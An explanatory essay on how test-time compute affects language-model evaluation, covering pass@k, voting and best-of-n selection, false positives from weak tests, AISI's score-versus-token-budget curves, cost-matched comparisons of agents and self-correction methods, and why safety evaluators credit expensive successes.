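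Models score much lower when every attempt at a question must be right. Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on a new set of questions from mathematics competitions and examinations. DeepSeek R1, the most consistent model they tested, got 81.1% of the questions right with a single answer and 69.5% when all 16 attempts in a batch had to be right. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 74.1% to 48.3%, and from 60.3% to 15.6% on questions from the 2024 AIME.

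Later models show the same pattern. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 model configurations 80 times each on competition mathematics. The median share of questions that a configuration solved at least once (pass@80) was 82%, but the median share that it solved all 80 times was 15%.

Requiring every attempt to succeed removes nearly all the credit for guessing, but it is very harsh when the number of attempts, k, is large. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question would score 44% with 16 attempts and less than 2% with 80, so scores are comparable only at the same k. The measure also doesn't detect memorised answers, which are perfectly consistent.

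The scores below come from the formulas and assume enough attempts to know each success rate exactly.

| Measure | Certain on half the problems, hopeless on the rest | Even chance on every problem | Blind guess among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| At least one of ten correct (pass@10) | 50% | 99.9% | 94% |
| At least five of ten correct (G-Pass@10, τ = 0.5) | 50% | 62% | 8% |
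| All ten correct | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Cover@0.2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Cover@0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting the full profile, meaning the probability of at least one success in k attempts, at least two, and so on up to k. The average of these probabilities is the model's ordinary accuracy, so the profile adds information about how its successes are spread. Ranking models by accuracy alone takes far less data. Rankings of the 20 configurations based on one response per question had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on all 80 responses.

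### Having a right answer and picking it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a user normally wants just one answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score from picking the best of k attempts with an oracle that already knows the unit tests. They also tried picking without an oracle, by taking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when they picked by log-probability and 77.5% when they picked with the oracle. They had in mind tools that complete code as a programmer types, where there are no tests to run yet and the programmer doesn't want to read 100 suggestions.

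Majority voting takes the most common answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts. If its wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, the right answer will win almost any large vote. But if the model makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, the mistake will usually win, and adding votes makes this more certain. Pass@k is close to 100% in both cases once k is large. Voting therefore gives no credit for rare successes and little for blind guessing. It also needs answers that match exactly, which rules out essays and most programs.

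Best-of-n uses a score instead of a vote. The system writes n answers, a second model rates each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest rating. This works for any kind of answer, and it can select a correct answer that appears only once, if the scoring model rates that answer highest. But a larger n also produces more wrong answers that the scoring model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher rating than any correct answer. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 1% with ten answers and 63% with 1,000. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n results improved at first as n grew, then got worse.

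In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how far these methods fell short. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 128 competition mathematics problems. The share with at least one correct answer, which they call coverage, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then used voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, to select an answer to each problem. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from selecting a correct answer for 40.5% of problems to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, it still selected a wrong answer for more than half the problems, although almost all of them had a correct one among the attempts.

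When users have a reliable verifier, as with formal proofs, pass@k measures the performance they get. Otherwise, it is only an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

### AlphaCode's ten submissions

Programming contests penalize wrong submissions, while pass@k does not. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that could write a huge number of programs for one problem but submit only ten. Brown and colleagues note that its results kept improving as it generated more programs, up to a million per problem. The difficulty was choosing which ten to submit without seeing the contest's hidden tests.

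AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which any contestant can see. This removed about 99% of them, but tens of thousands could still remain. The team therefore trained a separate model to generate new test inputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these inputs, whose correct outputs were unknown, and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

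The order works because correct programs must all behave the same way, while incorrect ones can behave in many different ways. This is majority voting on the programs' behavior rather than their text, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

The submission limit also makes the score a fairer measure of ability. A pass@k score at k = 1,000,000 would have credited AlphaCode if any of its million programs was correct. With ten submissions, it got credit only if its own filtering and grouping selected a correct program. The score still doesn't show how much compute a million attempts took, and some of the credit belongs to the test-input model and the selection procedure.

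*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that also reduces a large set of programs to ten representatives, but groups them by similarities in their code. It first discards programs that don't compile or are very short, then picks programs that differ from one another. It works in rounds and makes all its choices for a round before it receives the contest evaluator's results. Later rounds can draw on solutions kept from earlier ones, so their attempts are no longer independent.

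### Wrong answers that pass the tests

A system that writes programs can use unit tests to choose among its attempts, trying until one passes. Brown and colleagues got their most striking result this way. On SWE-bench Lite, a relative of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. But the same tests selected and graded the repairs, so a repair that passed without fixing the fault would still have counted.

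*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when wrong programs can pass the tests. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a correct program, which always passes, and a probability f of producing a wrong program that also passes. If the system keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct with probability p/(p + f). With p = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the result is correct 83% of the time, however many attempts the system is allowed. More attempts therefore can't make it as accurate as a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first try.

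To measure f, Stroebl and colleagues needed stricter tests than those used to select programs. HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, both have extended versions with many additional tests. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They kept the programs that passed the original tests and ran them on the extended ones. In one typical failure, the task was to return the positive numbers from a list. The program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

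Weaker models produced these false positives more often, and the rate fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose across several families of models. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, even with unlimited attempts. Their false positives were also less readable than correct programs and broke more of the prompt's naming and commenting rules.

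Further attempts can do harm. Easy tasks usually get a correct program within the first few tries, so the later tries go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If one attempt in 1,000 at a hard task is correct and five in 1,000 are wrong but pass, five out of six passing programs will be faulty. If a correct program earns one point and a faulty one that passes loses four, each passing program on this task loses more than three points on average, so it would be better to return nothing.

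Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real attempts, ignoring the cost of computation. When a fault did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When faults did more harm than that, the best limit was sometimes zero. Some models had a much higher best limit than others, especially when faults did little harm, because their false positives increased more slowly. The researchers could not explain the difference.

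The exact numbers apply to 2024 models, simple tasks and human-written tests. The ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, and it is lower the more of them the verifier accepts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling considerably. A proof checker doesn't accept invalid proofs, so with one, more attempts can only help.

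### How large the selection gap is now

Selection has improved since 2024 but is still far from perfect. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 186 recent competition mathematics problems from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and another 80 per problem from gpt-oss-20b at each of three levels of reasoning effort. A Qwen3.6 model then rated each response separately, without seeing the correct answer. It graded them on understanding of the problem, validity of the reasoning and whether the reasoning supported the conclusion.

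| Model | At least one of 80 correct | Highest-rated response correct | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |

The corresponding gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2024 was about 42 points with 100 attempts. The two studies used different models and problems, so improvements in scoring models may explain only part of the change. Selecting the right answer is also easier when a model produces it more often.

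The scoring model's weakness is clearer when it compares a correct response with an incorrect one. Over all the responses, it rated the correct one higher about 87% of the time, while a verifier that could see the reference answer did so about 98% of the time. Best-of-80 is harder than a single comparison because a correct response has to be rated above every incorrect one, so one convincing mistake is enough to make the model choose a wrong answer.

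Pass@k also does not account for the length of each attempt. The three gpt-oss results each used 80 attempts, but at high effort 16% of the responses reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort.

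## Reporting performance as a curve over the compute budget

A response that reaches its token limit before giving an answer counts as a failure, even if the model would have solved the task with more tokens. Raising the limit doesn't remove the problem, because some harder task will need more than the new limit allows. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposes plotting a model's performance against the compute it uses instead of reporting a single number. The UK's AI Security Institute applied this idea in the study by McFadyen and colleagues.

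They build the curve from individual runs. A run counts as zero until the model first submits a correct answer, and as one from then on. If run i first succeeds after κ_i tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

S_i(t) = 1 if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The curve shows the share of all runs, including those that never succeed, that have succeeded within a given number of tokens. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task and three succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 9 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 400,000 tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 9 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have reported 20%.

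A curve defined this way can never fall as the budget grows. Apart from sampling error, the score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on what the same system would score with more tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score with more tokens would probably be well above that bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the remaining tasks may be beyond the model or the harness may be limiting it, for example by failing to preserve earlier work.

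The bound also depends on counting any correct submission, even one that the model later replaced with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs, counting only the first or last submission, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. More tokens can therefore lower the score if only the last submission counts.

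Readers can seldom tell from published results where a score lies on the curve. The researchers reviewed 61 papers, announcements and leaderboards that described tests on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many submissions a model could make.

### What the usual budgets miss

The main experiment tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains tasks that a programmer would do from a command line, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The others were SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that models could not guess the answers. Each model attempted every task five times with oracle feedback and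 five times without.

All runs used the same simple harness. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. If a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the harness usually ended the run.

The table compares scores at the study's caps with scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow. Where the usual budgets vary, it uses the highest budget. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

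| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

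Performance on TerminalBench improved more per doubling of the budget than performance on Humanity's Last Exam. The total gain on TerminalBench was almost as small as on SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's usual budget was already close to the cap.

The two largest gains are uncertain. The study's margins are 11.0 points either way for FrontierMath and 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains themselves. Each of the twelve FrontierMath tasks counts for 8.3 points, so the whole gain there is about one and a half tasks. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

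McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling before the cap is at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this standard on TerminalBench. The standard is easy to meet, since two successes in that last doubling would be enough, out of the 430 runs a model made in one feedback condition.

The harness may partly explain the flat result on SWE-Bench Pro. With oracle feedback, only 0.3% of runs reached the 30-million-token cap, while 31% ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A larger cap could hardly have changed the score. A harness that pushed the model towards new approaches might have changed it, but the researchers tested only one harness and describe their results as a conservative estimate of what more compute can do.

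They added two sets of cybersecurity results from earlier tests, which used oracle feedback only. One covers 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The other covers The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour cyberattack. Three of five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens. The other two levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview at a high one.

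Until late 2025, a larger budget would have helped models little in such tests, because they soon lost track of what they were doing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the testing company Irregular, reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let these models solve about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time.

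### How newer models use more tokens

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. They measure reliability and efficiency only on tasks within reach.

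Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. According to the fitted trend, a FrontierMath task of average difficulty was about 63 percentage points more likely to be within reach for the newest model than for the oldest. The increase was 49 points on the capture-the-flag tasks, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.

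Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a capture-the-flag task, and about half as many on HealthBench, but the number showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On the hardest academic questions, newer models still search about as much for each problem they solve, but they succeed more often and on harder problems, and a test with a small budget misses much of this progress.

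It also tends to miss the longest tasks first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task takes a skilled person. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The scatter around this trend is large, but the trend means that a fixed cap is more likely to stop an agent before it finishes a long task than a short one.

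This distorts a popular measure of progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Forecasts that rely on small-budget tests could therefore be wrong about both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

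### Feedback and separate attempts

Some of the extra success came from oracle feedback, which told the model whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

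People with unanswered expert questions have no oracle, so the 9.3 points are the better guide to ordinary use. Even this figure is too high, because the evaluators used the answer key to find the correct answer among the model's submissions, although the model didn't learn which one it was. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

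Hackers, by contrast, often get feedback, because they can tell when a break-in has succeeded. A test without feedback would therefore be unrealistic for this kind of work. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that about $36 of computing was enough to raise an agent's success rate on one set of hacking tasks by more than 40%.

Feedback can also mislead a search. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents invent better machine-learning methods, scoring the results both in settings the agent can see and in hidden ones. Two of the heavier approaches were an evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered and selected programs, and a method that retrained the model on its own experimental results. Both maintained or raised their scores in the visible settings while their scores in the hidden settings fell. A curve based on the visible scores would have shown steady or rising ability. The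 curve should therefore plot scores from tests that the search could not use.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed their runs to compare serial and parallel compute. They estimated the effect of splitting a fixed budget among ten short runs instead of using it on one long run, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and the share of good answers on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. Scores rose by 6.3 points on TerminalBench and by 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

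Splitting a token budget across short runs helps only if each run is long enough to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 million or more on FrontierMath and 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent repairing software has to read the code before it can change anything, and each of the ten runs must repeat that reading.

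On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. With six models and twelve problems, this is only suggestive, but it affects how much credit a model should get for what it does with extra compute. In one long run, the model itself has to detect that an approach has failed and find another, while with ten restarts the verifier does much of that work.

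### Why safety evaluators credit expensive successes

An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network has to count a success however many tokens it took. An attack that works on the fiftieth try harms the hospital as much as one that works on the first, as long as the earlier failures went unnoticed. Safety tests are meant to show what a determined, well-funded person could get out of the model, so a test with a small budget can be falsely reassuring.

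According to Noam Brown's 2026 Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, developers typically run their tests for catastrophic misuse on less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, 100,000 times as much. Nobody has measured a full curve over such a range. But even a much smaller increase in budget could matter to a safety policy that requires extra precautions above a certain level of ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

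Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to regulation. Several laws single out powerful models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a California law. Ord argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^27. It would then be more capable than many regulated models while staying below both thresholds.

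The arithmetic comes from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Under that rule, increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, equivalent to 2.8 in training compute, which takes 10^24 to about 10^27. The later version says that ten times the inference compute can be equivalent to between 3 and 10 times the training compute. If that range held over all four steps, the equivalent training compute could be between about 10^26 and 10^28.

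The weak point is the assumption that the gains continue for so long. Ord notes that they often level off after a few tenfold increases, although developers keep finding ways to push the plateau back. The AISI results support this caution, since 625 times the usual budget brought almost no improvement on HealthBench. Ord also softened his earlier claim that inference scaling threatened to break training-compute thresholds. In the later version, he says that it complicates them, and that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute. He suggests that regulators could also rely on capability tests that assume large inference budgets.

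A large compute budget per task also limits how many tasks someone can run. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make stolen or freely downloadable models somewhat less useful to people who want to run them at scale. But someone who needs only a few successes, such as information that would help them get a chemical or biological weapon, can use all their compute on those. A curve gives evaluators information about both cases, because its left end shows what people with little money could do and its right end shows what a rich organisation could do on a handful of tasks.

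Tommaso Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026) adds that attackers can write many versions of a request, use other models to improve their attacks, and move compute to whatever seems to be working, rather than just running the evaluator's test for longer. Spending heavily is rational for them if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti concludes that evaluators should estimate risk at several levels of attacker effort, and that anyone who calls a model safe should state the conditions under which the claim holds, including the attacker's budget and strategy and how the model is deployed. Under this proposal, a developer might say that a model failed to complete an attack within 50 million tokens per run, a much narrower claim than that it cannot carry out the attack.

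Expensive successes are worth knowing about even if no attacker would pay for them today. Noam Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to elicit now might cost $100 next year. If so, testing current models with very large budgets would give governments and companies some warning of what cheap models will soon do.

### The cost of testing

Large budgets make tests more expensive, but a curve costs no more than its most expensive point, because one run capped at 50 million tokens also shows whether the model succeeded within 1 million, 10 million or any other budget below the cap. AISI's runs with that cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, running one model five times on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

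Beyond that, the compute required rises quickly. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much compute as the last. Testers are also short of time. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models than before (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026), and a tester with three days can't finish a run that takes a week.

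Evaluators can save money by testing every model on a small compute budget and spending more only on the best. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work on HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, in which researchers cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking. This approach is riskier when scores depend heavily on the budget. The first round would eliminate a model that scores poorly on a small budget but improves steadily with more compute, even though a safety evaluator might most need to know about that model. Spending more on the tasks each model has not yet solved avoids this problem, because only those tasks can raise its curve.

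### When two curves cross

Suppose system A solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while system B solves 30% and 60%. A is better at the small budget and B at the large one, so their ranking depends on the budget. A buyer who needs quick answers would choose A, and a safety evaluator would worry more about B.

People still want a single number, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, has reviewed ways to get one from a curve. The usual method is to compare scores at a fixed budget, which works well if the curves are nearly flat but leaves out a lot if they keep rising. An evaluator can also report the score at which a curve levels off, but some curves never do. Another option is to fix a target score and compare the budgets that systems need to reach it, but this gives no finite answer for a system that never reaches the target.

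Another option is to compare the agent's curve with a person's. Agents tend to do better than people at low spending and worse at high spending, so METR looks for the largest budget at which the agent still matches a person with the same budget. This number does not exist for an agent that beats people at every budget. It is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way.

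McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. For A and B, this could be as simple as reporting both pairs of scores. The budgets also need a common unit, since a token takes more compute on some models than on others.

Even a matched comparison can mislead if the systems would work differently under different limits. METR points out that a person who has a week for a job plans it differently from someone who has a day. Similarly, an agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, but go straight for an answer if told it has only one million. Using its score at the 1-million-token point of a long run would then underrate how well it does on a small budget. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice. An evaluator could measure it by limiting some runs to 1 million tokens, telling the agent about the limit,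 and comparing the results with the same point on the curve from the long runs.

### Beyond the tested range

Evaluators will not spend $10 million on every test, so they have to estimate the richest attackers' success rates by extending a curve measured at smaller budgets. A straight line fitted to success rates against the logarithm of the budget cannot be extended indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and there is evidence that gains shrink before that point.

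*When Agents Slow Down* measured the quality of agents' solutions in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Keeping the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from a batch that is ten times as large. Over the benchmarks combined, all four agent systems were still improving at 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets they improved more slowly than independent attempts would. Extrapolating from the steepest part of their curves would have overestimated their performance at those budgets.

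Forecasting from the start of a single run is harder still. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the first 5–20% of research agents' runs and asked how the best score so far would change. None did better than a baseline that assumed the score would stay where it was. An agent's best score rises in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the models kept predicting gains that did not happen.

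The forecasters learned more from several runs at the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks by how much room for improvement was left rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. Such a ranking would help an evaluator decide which tasks deserve a larger budget, but it does not predict what a model would achieve with that budget.

AISI is developing methods for forecasting high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget rises. Long flat stretches can mislead this check too, because a model can seem to have stopped improving shortly before it solves something new. AISI's cyber data would make a good test for either method. A forecaster could see each curve up to 10 million tokens and try to predict the 8% of tasks that models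 solved only between 10 million and 50 million.

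## Comparing systems at equal cost

Plotting a system's performance against its token budget shows how it improves as it uses more tokens. When an evaluator compares two methods, however, one may win only because it used more tokens. If retrying raises accuracy and a leaderboard lists only accuracy, a team can reach the top without any new idea by retrying more often than its rivals.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost. At the time, the elaborate agents LDB, Reflexion and LATS had some of the highest reported scores on HumanEval. LDB debugs programs that fail a test, Reflexion writes down why an attempt failed before trying again, and LATS runs a tree search over possible programs. The researchers reran all three alongside some very simple strategies. "Retry" asks the same model up to five times, until a program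 passes the example tests in the problem statement. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 across attempts, so that later ones vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation through four models | 85.0% | $0.27 |
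| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB did as well as warming, at 2.6 times the cost. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval, so readers had credited planning and reflection with gains that a few more tries might explain. HumanEval is an easy test by now, and they accept that the elaborate methods may help on harder programming tasks. But even a researcher who doesn't care about money, and only wants to know whether a new design works, has to rule out the possibility that the extra attempts produced the gains.

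### The Pareto frontier

One way to present such results is to plot accuracy against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on accuracy without costing more. In the table, retry is not on the frontier, because warming is both cheaper and more accurate. LDB is on it, but is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than warming. Over the five runs, LDB's accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%, so another set of runs could easily have taken LDB off the frontier.

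Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixtures of systems. Suppose a company sends a random 76% of its problems to warming and the rest to escalation. This costs $1.93, the same as giving GPT-4 one attempt at each problem, but the expected accuracy is 91.2% instead of 89.6%. They therefore leave the single GPT-4 attempt off their frontier. Mixing makes sense for a company with thousands of similar tasks, since it cares about the average. It makes less sense for someone with one important problem, who would rather not leave the choice of system to chance.

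*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach much more widely, running nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can navigate websites, one system cost $171 and another $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The cheaper system used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, but they also had different harnesses, so the comparison is between two complete systems and is weak evidence about either model alone.

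The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning effort setting gave the same or lower accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, but a place on the frontier doesn't mean a model is accurate. The researchers count using no agent as an option with zero accuracy and zero cost, so a model can be on the frontier because it has the best ratio of accuracy to cost, even if it fails most tasks and is no use to a buyer who needs 90% accuracy.

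### Self-correction against more attempts

Many methods have a model plan its answer, criticise it or rewrite it. Researchers often compare the result with a single attempt, although the method may use five or ten times as many tokens. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, asked how well the model would have done by using the same number of tokens to make independent attempts and take a majority vote.

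The experiment used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. Mirzaei generated 16 independent attempts at each question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure the accuracy of a vote among one to 16 attempts. This gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens, which Mirzaei used to compare each of seven methods with voting at the same number of generated tokens, counting any tokens the method used for criticism.

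Self-Refine, for example, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times. With the largest model on MATH-500, it got 66.7% of questions right using 2,627 tokens per question, while voting with that many tokens got 73.0%. A single ordinary attempt also got 66.7%, using only 543 tokens.

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse, by 3.6 to 14.1 percentage points. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own work. Some of these ten results may be due to chance, since only two remain significant under the strictest correction for making 36 comparisons at once. However, the three methods that relied on self-inspection scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

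The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the model and a vote each chose an answer from the same eight solutions, all written by the model. With the smallest model, voting scored 8.0 points higher on GSM8K and 11.3 points higher on MATH-500. With the middle one, it scored 5.3 and 17.3 points higher. With the largest, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. The gap shrank mainly because the largest model agreed with the majority more often. When it overruled the majority and exactly one of the two answers was right, its choice was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.

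The results for the largest model are also sensitive to the limit on answer length. Mirzaei stopped every generation at 1,024 tokens. A method that depends on one long answer fails if that answer is cut off, while a vote can lose a few answers with little effect. When only the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method produced a readable answer are counted, having the model pick from eight solutions goes from 2.4 points behind voting at equal cost to 2.7 points ahead. Those questions are probably easier than average, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

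In its original form, Reflexion tries again only if the model rates its own answer as wrong. The smallest model rated all of its answers as right, so it never tried again, and its good score relative to its cost came from a single attempt at each question. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy and cost would have credited that score to reflection. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect, its score fell below that of voting at equal cost.

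Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, report what looks like the opposite result. Their method makes eight attempts, puts each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then takes a vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.4% for an ordinary vote among eight attempts to 58.0%. But each round takes three calls to the model, so each attempt needs 13 calls and the whole method needs 104, compared with eight for the ordinary vote. Bilal and colleagues say they matched the number of attempts, not the compute. The gain is large enough that an ordinary vote using 104 calls might not match it, but someone would have to run that vote to find out.

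Both studies used small models on mathematics, where answers can be compared exactly and voting is easy. McFadyen and colleagues' results for long runs on FrontierMath suggest that larger models may revise their work better. A model that can run tests on its program also gets outside information, which Mirzaei's models never had.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and cost into one number, the expected cost of getting a correct answer. If each attempt costs C and succeeds independently with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost is C/R.

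Suppose a cheap system charges $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while an expensive one charges $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheap system needs 20 attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $1.00, compared with $1.67 for the expensive system. If checking each attempt costs another $1, a correct answer costs $21.00 with the cheap system and $2.78 with the expensive one. The expensive system costs less overall once a check costs more than about 3.5 cents, because it needs only about one check per success while the cheap system needs 20. The cheap system is therefore the better choice for a programmer with automatic tests, but a much worse one for a lawyer who has to read every draft.

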